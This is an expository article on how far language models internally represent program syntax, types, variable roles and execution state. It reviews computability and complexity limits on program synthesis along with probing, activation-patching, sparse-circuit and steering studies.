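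To see why, suppose that a checker could always tell whether a program returns the largest number in every non-empty list. Then take any program `p` and input `x`, and give the checker this function:

```
def candidate(numbers):
    p(x)
    return largest(numbers)
```

If `p` stops on `x`, `candidate` then returns the right answer for every list, but if `p` runs forever, `candidate` never returns anything. The checker would therefore determine whether `p` stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

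The theorem also applies to language models, however much text they generate, because the software that runs them is an algorithm. It still allows many useful checkers, which can answer "unknown" or require a proof along with the program. A synthesiser also chooses which program to write, so it can submit `largest` and never has to handle a program like `candidate`.

### How hard it is to find a program

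Even when checking a program is easy, finding one may take too long. *On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, uses this to argue that language models won't make programming obsolete.

Its main example uses types as specifications. The type (A → B) → ((B → C) → (A → C)) specifies a function that chains two others together, such as λf.λg.λx.g(f(x)). No function in this notation, the simply typed λ-calculus, has the type A → B, because the notation provides no way to get a B from an A. Statman proved in 1979 that deciding whether a given type has a matching program is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. According to the article, the general consensus is that such problems take exponential time, so synthesis from a specification of size n would take on the order of 2ⁿ steps.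 Formal specification languages are parts of English apart from their notation, so synthesis from English can't be any easier.

PSPACE-completeness does not support a figure as strong as 2ⁿ. If PSPACE is larger than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, then no polynomial-time algorithm handles every case, but there could still be one much faster than 2ⁿ. A recent surprise shows why this matters. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula, takes at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps for n variables and some constant c > 0. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation. For formulas with m clauses, OpenAI's algorithm takes time

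(n + m)<sup>O(1)</sup> · 2<sup>O(n log log n / √log n)</sup>

The strong version of the hypothesis is also false, so many hardness results that assumed either version have lost their support, though they may still be true. The argument about synthesis is unaffected because it doesn't assume the hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, also explains that the algorithm does not extend even to all of NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check.

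The argument assumes that P ≠ PSPACE, which is unproved. This would follow from P ≠ NP, but that was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). A proof in November that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, provides no technique for separating the traditional classes, according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

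If P and PSPACE differ, every model that writes a polynomial number of tokens will fail on some specifications, because it does only a polynomial amount of work. But these may be specifications that nobody would ever write. English can express the hardest formal specifications as well as simple ones like "return the largest number in a list". The article lists programming based on the Hindley–Milner type system among the approaches that sometimes need unreasonable resources. Yet OCaml and Haskell compilers can infer types this way every day because programmers seldom write code that triggers the worst case.

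Logical formulas show the same gap between worst cases and ordinary ones. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the new algorithm still searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will ever beat the solvers engineers already use, even though those solvers have no such worst-case guarantee. The December post acknowledges that P ≠ NP could be true even if solvers and neural networks handle the problems people care about.

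This rebuts the claim that language models must fail at ordinary programming, but it doesn't show that ordinary programming is easy for them. Nobody has a mathematical description of the tasks programmers give models, so only experiments can show how hard those tasks are.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

Zhai and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist by constructing them, and the proofs about intermediate steps work the same way. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to predict examples better. It may never reach the constructed weights, and a trained model that checks types correctly may do so in some other way.

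Zhai and colleagues trained transformers and recurrent networks to check types in synthetic programs, whose functions call one another, sometimes with arguments of the wrong type. As the networks grew, the transformers outperformed the recurrent networks, even though the recurrent networks read each program in both directions. The main comparison uses accuracy on the training programs, which Zhai and colleagues consider the better indicator of what a network can express. Because it uses training accuracy, the comparison is weak evidence that the transformers learned a general procedure for checking types.

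*Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) notes that it is largely unclear how such constructions relate to performance on real data. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* partly addresses this with a proof about training, for state-tracking tasks like the five-variable loop. However, ordinary source files seldom contain a list of a program's states in order.

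## Small models trained from scratch on programs

Researchers can study what training produces by training a small model from random weights on programs they generated themselves. They then know everything in its training data, and can save copies of the model during training to see when an ability appears. Webb and Ramapuram (2026), in *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation*, describe a 280-million-parameter model that costs less than $200 in computing to train. It learns to compare the results of short integer calculations, with perfect accuracy for values within the range in its training data. For pairs of equal numbers outside that range, its accuracy averages 46 per cent. Webb and Ramapuram know which values are outside the range because they built the training set. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5, but couldn't know which of the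 programs were new to it.

### A model that writes programs for a robot

Jin and Rinard used Karel, a teaching language from the 1970s whose programs move a robot around an 8 × 8 grid of obstacles and markers. They kept five operations. `move` takes the robot one square forward unless an obstacle blocks it, `turnLeft` and `turnRight` turn it in place, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove a marker on its square. Their version has no loops or conditionals, so each operation produces exactly one new program state.

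Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs for a robot on a grid, each six to ten operations long, and ran each program on five random grids. Each training text contained the five input grids and their outputs, written with one token per square, followed by the program. The text therefore showed where the robot began and ended but not where it was in between. Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million parameters to predict the next token of these texts, then had it write programs for new sets of input and output grids. By the end of training, 92.4 per cent of the programs it wrote turned all five inputs into the right outputs.

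Jin and Rinard added nothing to help the model interpret the examples, which Bender and Koller had thought a learner would need.

The model learned to write correct programs late in training. For the first half, it wrote repetitive programs and was right about 10 per cent of the time. At one point it answered every specification with nine `pickMarker` operations in a row. Over the next quarter its programs became much more varied, but accuracy only reached 25 per cent. In the last quarter the variety stayed about the same while accuracy climbed above 90 per cent. Jin and Rinard call these phases babbling, syntax acquisition and semantics acquisition. The finished model's programs were also shorter, on average, than the random ones in the corpus, so imitating the look of those programs can't explain all of the improvement.

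To test whether the model tracked the robot, Jin and Rinard saved the model's hidden states as it wrote programs, averaged them over all the layers, and ran the programs to get the true states. They trained probes on the averaged hidden states to predict the robot's position relative to its starting square, the direction it faced, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. These three features are an abstraction of the program state in Cousot's sense, because they leave out the rest of the grid. They scored the probes by the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

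Over the second half of training, this score and the share of correct programs rose together, with an R² between 0.82 and 0.90 depending on the probe. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two measures that improve with training tend to correlate.

Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict states that the program had not yet reached. In the table below, "current state" means the state after the operation the model is about to write. The last row is a baseline that predicts no change from the true current state.

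| Score (%) | Current state | One operation later | Two operations later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| Probe with one hidden layer | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| Probe with two hidden layers | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Baseline | 100.0 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

Five of the six predictions about later states are worse than the baseline. Only the largest probe beats it, two operations ahead, and by less than two points. The comparison favors the baseline, though, because it starts from the true current state, while the probes have to extract that state from the model's hidden states. If the largest probe were only reusing its estimate of the current state, its score should fall about as steeply as the baseline's, but the probe loses 5 points over two operations and the baseline loses 24. The hidden states therefore probably contain some information about operations that the model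 has yet to write. Some of this information could come straight from the specification, since near the end of a program the state two operations ahead may be the one in the requested output grid.

### Changing the rules to test the probe

The probes themselves may have learned to execute the programs, using hidden states that hold only a record of the grids and operations. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the rules of the language, ran the same programs under the new rules, and trained new probes to predict the resulting program states from the original hidden states. If the hidden states hold only a record of the text, the probes should be equally accurate under both sets of rules.

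They tried two alternatives. Suppose the robot faces north and the program is `turnRight`, `move`. Under the original rules, it ends up one square to the east. The "flip" rules exchange left and right, so it ends up one square to the west. Under the "adversarial" rules, `turnRight` moves the robot forward and `move` turns it left, which puts it one square to the north, facing west. The scores for the current state were:

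| Score (%) | Original rules | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Probe with one hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Probe with two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Probes scored higher with the original rules in every comparison, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the hidden states hold more than a record of the text. Scores fell least for the flipped rules, as expected, because a probe that can extract the robot's real path only has to mirror it.

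The test has two weaknesses. Four of the five operations turn the robot under the adversarial rules, compared with two under the original rules, so its direction changes more often and is harder to predict regardless of what the model has learned. The specification also contains output grids, which Jin and Rinard computed with the original rules, so the original probe would have an advantage even if the model only recorded the text. In a further test, they replaced the output grids with empty ones and fed the model ready-made programs, and the advantage over the flip rules almost vanished. For the state after the last operation the model had read, the largest probe scored 82.5 per cent with the original rules, 82.4 with flip and 77.7 with adversarial.

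In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) acknowledge that their earlier alternatives weren't valid baselines and introduce a better one. They rotate three operations, so that `turnRight` acts as `turnLeft`, `turnLeft` as `move`, and `move` as `turnRight`. This is the same language with its names exchanged, so a model trained on it would do just as well. Any advantage the original rules still have must therefore come from what this particular model learned in training. They also replace each output grid with a copy of the input, which removes the other problem.

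Every probe showed the advantage, though it was smaller than the raw scores would suggest. For states after six to ten operations, which the model had seen as outputs in training, the largest probe scored about 51 per cent, 15 points more than its counterpart for the rotated rules. For states after one to five or eleven to fifteen operations, it scored about 58 per cent, 7 points more than its counterpart. The second result matters more because the training texts contained no programs of those lengths, so the model can't simply have recalled the states from outputs it had seen.

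The robot's state can therefore be recovered from the model, and this is partly due to the model rather than the probe. Neither study altered the hidden states to see whether the model would write a different program, so they don't establish that it uses this information. Averaging over the layers also hides which layers contain the information. The programs have no loops or branches, so the model never has to determine which operation runs next, which is much of the difficulty in ordinary code.

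### Looking up a variable

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, did intervene on hidden states, in a model with 37.8 million parameters and 12 layers. Its task was to look up the value of a variable. Each program has sixteen assignments and a query at the end. A shortened one might be:

```
b = 8
k = 3
q = b
m = k
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8, because `z` takes its value from `q`, which takes its value from `b`. The lines with `k` and `m` are distractors. In the training programs, the chain that leads to the answer is up to four assignments long, and some distractors branch off from it.

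This model also went through three phases. At first it learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12 per cent of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent as the model learned to answer with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut often works because the generator tends to start long chains near the top. After a long plateau, accuracy jumped to 99 per cent, and it ended above 99.9. Five more training runs with different random seeds followed the same pattern.

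Wu and colleagues used interchange interventions, a form of activation patching, to trace how the trained model finds the answer. They replaced activations in one run with those from a second run. For the program above, the second run might start with `b = 5`, and a swap succeeds if it changes the answer from 8 to 5.

In the early layers, the swap works at the token `8`. Attention heads in layers 6 and 7 then copy the value to the `b` in `q = b`. Other heads, in layers 7 to 9, copy it to the `q` in `z = q` and then to the `z` in the query. Three heads in layer 11 move it to the colon, where the model produces its answer. The value of `k` never enters this path.

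An attention head can only pick out the right value if that value comes with the name of its variable. Wu and colleagues found that the hidden state on the right-hand side of an assignment encodes the number in ten directions and the name of the variable on the left in a separate set of 26. The hidden state at the `8` therefore encodes both "8" and "b", and a head working at the `b` in `q = b` can look for a match. Swapping only the number directions succeeded in 92 per cent of cases, and swapping only the name directions succeeded in 87 per cent. These swaps show that the model causally uses this information, which is a stronger result than any of the robot experiments provide.

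The model kept its early shortcut after learning the lookup. If the answer is on line 1, the first layers usually move the number directly to the colon instead of passing it along the chain. This affects how the model handles unfamiliar programs. When Wu and colleagues varied program length from 2 to 25 lines, accuracy stayed high if the answer was on line 2 or later, but if it was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply below 14 lines and above 17.

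Accuracy also stayed high for chains of up to 13 assignments, as long as the answer wasn't on the first two lines. This is hard to explain if the model needs a new layer for every link, because it has only 12 layers. Perhaps it joins links in pairs, so that the `z` line receives what the `q` line has already received from `b`. That would let it follow a long chain in a few layers, but the published interventions, which trace chains of up to four assignments, don't show whether it does this.

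Wu and colleagues first expected the model to simulate the program line by line. They trained linear probes at the end of each line to predict the values of all 26 possible variables. Probes on the best layer predicted the right value for only 31 per cent of the assigned variables, and the complete program state 9 per cent of the time. The model apparently leaves each value near the line that assigned it until a later line uses it. It gets the right result without storing all the current values in one place, at least in a form that a linear probe can read. These probe results alone might have suggested that the model tracked no variables.

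### A circuit for closing quotes

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models on Python code written by larger models. They wanted networks simple enough to trace one connection at a time. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

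The researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. A circuit here is a set of neurons and channels, where a channel is one of the numbers in a hidden state. They froze every node outside the circuit at its average value over the training text. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86 per cent.

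One of the tasks is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. After `print('hello`, the next token should be `')` and not `")`. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works like this:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes positive at either kind of opening quote. It marks where a string starts.
2. Another neuron in the same layer becomes positive for `("` and negative for `('`. In this example it is negative.
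3. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to determine which position gets the most weight. That is the opening quote.
4. The same head copies the second neuron's output from there to the end of the text. A negative number raises the score of `')`, and a positive one raises the score of `")`.

Gao and colleagues found that their circuits were both sufficient and necessary for the task. The model could still do the task when they froze everything outside a circuit, but it performed far worse when they froze only the few nodes inside it.

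The first of these tests is easier to pass than it seems. A post on the forum LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduces the main results on models trained on simple stories, then applies the same search to a nonsense task, in which the correct next word is "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A model trained on stories wouldn't do this, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. A real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. Some nodes also changed their role when the rest of the network was removed. The search can apparently build a mechanism that the full model never used, by switching off the right parts. The post's experiments set nodes outside the circuit to zero, which its author suspects is less faithful than freezing them at their averages, and they don't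 include the quote circuit. For that circuit, Gao and colleagues also used activation patching to check their descriptions of the nodes.

Their most convincing evidence comes from a circuit whose mechanism predicted the model's mistakes. The circuit determines whether a list should end with `]` or `]]`, which depends on how deeply the list is nested. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding tokens. A later attention head then checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. If this description is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and the unpruned model did. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment also made it mistake a flat list for a nested one. Zhai and colleagues proved that a transformer can have weights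 that parse nested code exactly, but here training produced a rough estimate that works on lists of ordinary length.

Another circuit helps track a variable's type. If the code starts with `current = set()`, a later line should continue `current` with `.add`; if it starts with `current = ""`, with `+=`. An attention head in layer 4 copies the name `current` to the token that holds the value. A head in layer 6 later uses the name to find that token and copies its content to the end of the text. This is close to the lookup that Wu and colleagues found, but this model was trained on much more realistic code. Gao and colleagues are less sure of this circuit than of the one for quotes and describe it as only partly interpretable.

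At the same loss on the training text, sparse models have circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary dense models, but they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a network of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

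Most of the sparse Python model remains unexplained, even though it was designed to be easy to read. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) took single weights from the model and had a language model write a short description of when each one matters. They accepted a description only if it held up on new text. About 15 per cent of the nonzero weights had descriptions that passed, compared with 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70m, a small dense model.

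### What carries over to large models

Small models are most useful for disproving claims that something is impossible. One counterexample, however small the model, is enough to refute the claim that next-token prediction can never produce a representation of program states, or that a transformer needs a built-in memory to look up variables.

Small models can also suggest what to look for in larger ones. For example, ordinary dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists as the bracket circuit. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model together with "bridges", simple maps that translate its hidden states into those of an existing dense model and back. They changed the sparse model's quote-type channel from double to single and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote then rose steeply.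 A similar edit, meant to make it expect a colon at the end of a line, had a weaker effect. The dense model had only four layers, so it was much smaller than the models that people use to write software.

The robot model gets its task as grids, and the other models only continue code. None of these experiments includes a description in English, so they can't show how a model turns a request like "return the largest number in a list" into a program.

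The training data is another obstacle. Wu and colleagues report that in early versions of their task, with fewer distractors or shorter chains, models found shortcuts and never learned to follow the assignments. The researchers had to adjust the generator until shortcuts stopped working. Nobody has done this for the code on GitHub, where a variable's value can often be guessed from its name or a familiar pattern. A large model may have learned to follow assignments, to use shortcuts, or to do both, as Wu and colleagues' final model does. Only experiments on the large model itself can determine which.

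## Reading syntax, types and variable behaviour from trained models

Karmakar and Robbes introduced probing for models trained on real code in 2021. Their probes predicted simple properties of a program, such as its length, from the model's hidden states. In *AST-Probe* (2022), Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues set out to recover the whole syntax tree.

The method first turns each syntax tree into a list of numbers, one for each pair of neighbouring tokens. Each number reflects how high in the tree the branches of the two tokens meet. In `a * b + c`, the largest number falls between `b` and `+`, so the expression splits there first and `a * b` stays together. Splitting each part again at its largest number rebuilds the shape of the tree. The probe projects the model's hidden states onto a smaller space and estimates the numbers from the distances between neighbouring tokens there. It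 also predicts the name of each node.

On Python, the best of five models reached an F1 score of 0.75. F1 combines the share of predicted nodes that are correct with the share of true nodes that the probe finds. A network with random weights above its first layer scored 0.37. Scores peaked in the middle layers, and 64 to 128 of the 768 dimensions were enough. But a model trained only on books and English Wikipedia scored 0.68, slightly better than one of the models trained on code. The probe was trained on 20,000 parsed programs, so it may have learned much of the grammar from them and needed little from the model beyond a good record of nearby tokens.

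*What Do They Capture?* (2022) examined attention weights and reported that they align strongly with the syntax tree. Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, objected that this analysis counted only weights above 0.3, which leaves out more than 99.5 per cent of them. The heads that scored best often just attended to the next token, which is nearly always related to the current one. With a threshold of 0.05, the best heads covered 30 to 40 per cent of the syntactic relations and about half of the relations between variables whose values depend on each other.

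Attention links between keywords and variables were mostly missing. In one example, `if` attended to the operator `is` but not to the variable in the condition. The hidden states had a similar gap. For CodeT5, clustering the hidden states correctly identified the distance between a keyword and a variable in the syntax tree for 78 per cent of the closest pairs, but only 48 per cent of the most distant. Models with billions of parameters generally did worse than smaller ones.

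Zhai and colleagues proved that a transformer can build exact syntax trees, so Anand and colleagues go too far in suggesting that this could be a fundamental limitation of transformers. Information can also reach a token in two steps through another token, so a missing attention link doesn't mean that the information is missing. The criticism of the threshold is sound, however, and it rules out much of the early evidence drawn from attention.

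### Empty values and declared types

A model could represent every syntax tree perfectly without any information about what the variables contain. One basic property of a variable is nullability, which is whether its value may be empty (usually `None` in Python). If `largest` returned `None` for an empty list, `largest(scores) + 1` would crash whenever `scores` was empty, so a careful programmer would check the result before adding 1.

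In 2025, the research group dmodel wrote 15 small programs that test whether a model can follow nullable values. They had models of various sizes, saved at different points in training, complete the programs. The models learned to handle nullability within a local stretch of code, meeting many of the requirements of Python's type checker, before they could follow it through a whole program. In the example above, a model at the earlier stage of training might add a check for a variable set to `None` a few lines up, but miss that `largest` can return `None`.

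The group then trained a probe on the models' hidden states to predict whether a variable is nullable each time a program reads it. Nullability became recoverable as the models grew and trained for longer. Anand and colleagues found the opposite trend for syntax, although the two studies measured different properties in different ways. Fifteen programs is also a very small sample, and a model may complete some of them by recognising familiar patterns, such as a search function that returns `None` when it finds nothing.

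North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo (2025), in *Beyond Syntax*, looked for attention heads that always give the most weight to a variable's type when processing its name. They used code in Python, Java and Go. Java puts the type before the name, as in `int x`, while Go puts it after, as in `var x int`. Each of the three models they examined, with 2.8 to 7 billion parameters, had heads that did this in all three languages.

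They then trained a separate probe for each language to predict a variable's type from the hidden state at its name. Most of these probes also worked on the other two languages. In the two larger models, every probe was at least 95 per cent accurate on both of the other languages. The lowest accuracy was 72 per cent, for the Go probe tested on Java in the smallest model.

To test whether the heads supplied this information, North and colleagues set their output to zero and ran the same probes again. Every probe had been perfect on its own language. Afterwards, the accuracies were:

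| Accuracy without the heads (%) | Python | Java | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 55 | 85 | 40 |
| GPT-J 6B | 30 | 95 | 85 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44 | 98 | 91 |

The heads clearly matter for Python, but Java types can mostly be recovered without them. North and colleagues speculate that the models convert other languages into something like Python internally, and say this needs more investigation.

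The test measures only whether the type can be recovered from the model, so it doesn't show that the model uses the type when it generates code. Looking up a declared type is also easier than the type inference in Zhai and colleagues' theorem, because the answer is already in the text. North and colleagues leave function scope, meaning where in a program a name is valid, to future work.

### Eleven roles for a variable

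A type restricts which values a variable can hold, but not how they change while the program runs. In `largest`, `n` and `best` both hold numbers but change in different ways. Jorma Sajaniemi, who studied how people understand programs, described such patterns of change in work published in 2002 and 2005 and called them variable roles. There are eleven:

| Role | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Fixed value | keeps its first value |
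| Stepper | moves through a predictable series, such as 0, 1, 2 |
| Walker | moves through a data structure |
| Follower | takes on the values of another changing variable |
| Most-recent holder | holds the latest value |
| Most-wanted holder | holds the best value so far |
| Gatherer | combines values, as a running total does |
| One-way flag | has two possible values and changes at most once |
| Container | gains or loses elements |
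| Organizer | only reorders its elements |
| Temporary | holds a value briefly |

A role is an abstraction of the trace, in Cousot's sense. It describes how a variable's successive values are related without giving the values. The variable `best` is a most-wanted holder in any program that updates it this way, whether the numbers are prices or temperatures.

In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models represent these roles. They wrote rules that assign roles automatically, without running the code. The rules label a variable a most-wanted holder, for example, if a comparison decides whether a new value replaces the old one. They applied the rules to 126,926 files in C, C++, JavaScript, Python and Ruby and found at least one role for about 1.74 million variables, only 1,499 of which were most-wanted holders.

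The labels vary in quality. In a human check of 660 variables, the rules correctly labelled all 19 most-wanted holders but also gave that label to two other variables. They missed more than half of the most-recent holders.

For the main test, Vasson and colleagues paired each variable that had a given role with one that didn't. The two variables came from the same language, had the same kind of declaration, and appeared in code that was as similar as possible. For 4,238 pairs, they took hidden states from four layers in each of five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. A transformer's hidden state at a token reflects only the text up to that token, so they inserted an extra mention of the variable, such as `print(best)`, after the relevant statement or loop header and took the hidden state there.

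They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen variable with the role gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. They also made 1,698 pairs in which one program is an edited version of the other and the variable no longer has its role. One edit changed `total += result` to `total = result`, which turns a gatherer into a most-recent holder. For these pairs they measured how often the original scored higher. The ranges cover the five models:

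| What predicts the role | AUROC, matched pairs | Originals ranked above edits |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden state | 0.906–0.913 | 81–88% |
| Probe on an SAE's reconstruction | 0.857–0.881 | 74–78% |
| Probe on 64 SAE features | 0.853–0.878 | 72–75% |
| One SAE feature | 0.722–0.782 | 62–71% |

The best single feature predicts a role much worse than 64 features together, so no single feature represents a role, though its label might suggest that it does. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the same feature was the best predictor of both followers and most-recent holders; high activation indicated one role and low activation the other. The reconstruction also loses some of the information that distinguishes an original from its edited version.

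### Why a good ranking can give bad decisions

Vasson and colleagues turned each probe's scores into yes-or-no answers using a threshold chosen on separate matched pairs. The probes still assigned the original role to 68 to 71 per cent of the edited variables, even though they usually scored the originals higher.

Suppose someone edits the conditional in `largest` from `if n > best:` to `if n > 0:`. `best` then holds the latest positive number, and the function returns 5 for [3, 7, 5]. The variable has become a most-recent holder, but the loop, the conditional and the name `best` remain. If the probe gives the original 0.9 and the edited version 0.8, it ranks them correctly. But if ordinary variables without the role mostly score around 0.2, a sensible threshold might be 0.5, and the edited version would be wrongly classified as having the role.

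A higher threshold wouldn't necessarily help. In a second program, the original might score 0.7 and the edited version 0.6. A threshold of 0.75 would reject that original but accept the edited version of `largest`. Ranking compares two versions of the same program, so everything they share cancels out, but a threshold has to work across programs that differ in many other ways. The probe's score therefore seems to depend partly on the variable's behaviour and partly on code that usually accompanies that behaviour.

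The results for most-wanted holders fit this explanation. On the matched pairs, a simple classifier that counted short runs of characters in the preceding code reached an average precision of 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the probe, 0.75 for a single SAE feature and, again, 0.5 for guessing. On the edited pairs for all roles, the same kind of classifier ranked the original higher 75 per cent of the time. The hidden states contain information that this classifier can't extract from the text, but a better text-only classifier might close some of the gap.

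The SAE feature for most-wanted holders in Gemma 3 4B shows the problem even more clearly. Its AUROC is 0.848 on the matched pairs but 0.474 on the edited ones, slightly worse than guessing. The feature apparently responds to the general idea of a maximum or minimum, whether or not the variable holds one. Its automatically generated description is "highest or lowest extremes", and the feature also responds to English text about finding the lowest fares.

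The evidence from edited programs also depends on the accuracy of their labels. Language models labelled each edit by whether it removed the role, and nobody ran the programs to check the labels.

### Names, position and language

The name `best` strongly hints at the variable's role, so a probe might depend on it. To test this, Vasson and colleagues replaced the names of the variables being classified with neutral ones in 100 matched pairs per role, changing nothing else. The probes' AUROC fell by only 0.6 to 1.7 points, to between 0.878 and 0.887. The AUROC of a classifier given only the name fell from 0.602 to 0.492, about the level of guessing. The probes therefore don't depend mainly on the variable's own name, though other names and comments in the code could have given hints. Renaming did change the probes' yes-or-no answer for about one variable in nine.

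The position of the hidden state matters far more. In one layer of each model, Vasson and colleagues trained separate probes at three positions:

| Position of the hidden state | Originals ranked above edits |
|---|---|
| The variable's name in the original code | 50–59% |
| The end of the statement | 79–92% |
| The inserted mention | 86–92% |

The low scores in the first row don't mean that the models failed to track roles. In the edit from `total += result` to `total = result`, the text up to and including `total` is the same in both versions, so the hidden states there are identical and no probe could tell them apart. Vasson and colleagues count a tie as half right, so such pairs pull the score towards 50 per cent. A probe can recover the information by the end of the statement, without any inserted text.

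Results also vary between languages. For steppers, the average AUROC was 0.972 in Python but only 0.682 in JavaScript, even though the training data included both. A high average across roles and languages can therefore hide a weak result for one combination.

A model may hold information about a variable's role that it can't easily report. Vasson and colleagues also gave models a definition of a role and eight examples, then asked whether a variable had that role. The most accurate of twelve models, Gemma 3 27B, was right 72 per cent of the time on balanced pairs, where guessing gives 50. Before renaming, the probes had a balanced accuracy of 83 per cent on the pairs used for the renaming test. The models and pairs differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

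### Steering a variable's role

Vasson and colleagues steered three Gemma models on short Python problems to find out whether the models use this information when they write code. In some runs they added an SAE feature's direction to the hidden states at every new token, and in others they changed the model's weights to remove the direction. They then used their rules to check whether the resulting program contained a variable with the role, and ran three tests to check that the program worked.

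Adding a direction had little effect. In Gemma 2 2B, on tasks where the reference solution had the role but the model's normal answer didn't, steering produced the role in at most 19 per cent of cases for five representative features. Steering did change some of the syntax that tends to accompany a role. For example, steering towards steppers increased the share of programs that called `range` by 20 percentage points.

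Removing a direction had a much larger effect, but usually broke the program:

| | Role disappeared | New program passed | Old and new both passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41 of 91 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72 of 109 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 131 of 187 | 15 | 13 |

Steering can remove a most-wanted holder, a variable that stores the best value found so far, just by breaking the whole program. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the feature for this role eliminated the role in every eligible case, but so did removing at least one of the randomly chosen features. A fair comparison with random features therefore has to count only role changes that come with a working program. On that count, the selected features outperformed the random ones by 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points for removal and by 0.9 to 1.9 for addition, but the 95 per cent confidence interval included zero in all six comparisons.

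In a further experiment, they steered the models with directions from both probes and SAEs, choosing the strength on practice tasks so that the total number of working programs did not fall. The best strength was zero, meaning no steering, in ten of eleven combinations of model and role. The exception was the most-wanted holder in Gemma 2 2B. On five new tasks, steering with the probe's direction produced this role three times and steering with the SAE feature's direction produced it four times, compared with once for a random direction in the hidden states. With each of these three directions, only one program both had the role and passed its tests.

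In one case, adding the most-wanted-holder direction changed a model's answer from just `return 0` to a working search that kept the most frequent item found so far. Vasson and colleagues describe this example as cherry-picked. In six cases they drew at random, every program failed its tests.

These experiments don't rule out that models use role information. The samples are small, and without steering the three models solved only 33, 14 and 67 of the 121 problems. A correct program may not need the role. For example, `return max(numbers)` has no best-so-far variable. The directions also come from hidden states taken after the relevant code, when the variable's behaviour is already visible in the text. The choice between a loop and `max` comes earlier, and the model may represent that choice in a different direction.

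## Whether a model works out a program's result internally

A variable's role doesn't determine its values, so a model could represent every role and still be unable to predict what a program returns. If the model has to give the result as its next token, it can't write down intermediate steps and must compute the result in one forward pass, a single run through its layers.

*Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models, argues that models reconstruct a program's state from the statistical regularities of code, such as the predictable ways programmers declare and update variables, rather than genuinely simulating execution. But the two are compatible. The small model that Wu and colleagues trained also learned only from the statistics of its programs, and it developed a mechanism that copies a value from one assignment to the next.

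### Two readings of one hidden state

Chen and colleagues generated short Python programs whose result is always a single digit. Each prompt ends with a comment for the model to complete. This is one of their loops, slightly shortened:

```
def step(turns, a, b):
    for _ in range(turns):
        a, b = b, a + 1
    return a

output = step(4, 3, 4)
# The value of output is "
```

The pair (`a`, `b`) starts at (3, 4), then becomes (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 5) and finally (5, 6). The next token should therefore be 5, a digit that appears nowhere in the prompt.

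The 24,300 programs are divided into six equal groups. Programs in one group only pass a value along unchanged, while those in three others do arithmetic, choose between branches or call nested functions. The fifth group uses loops, and the sixth has the same computations written out line by line. Chen and colleagues tested sixteen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and studied Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in the most detail. It has 28 layers, numbered from 0 to 27.

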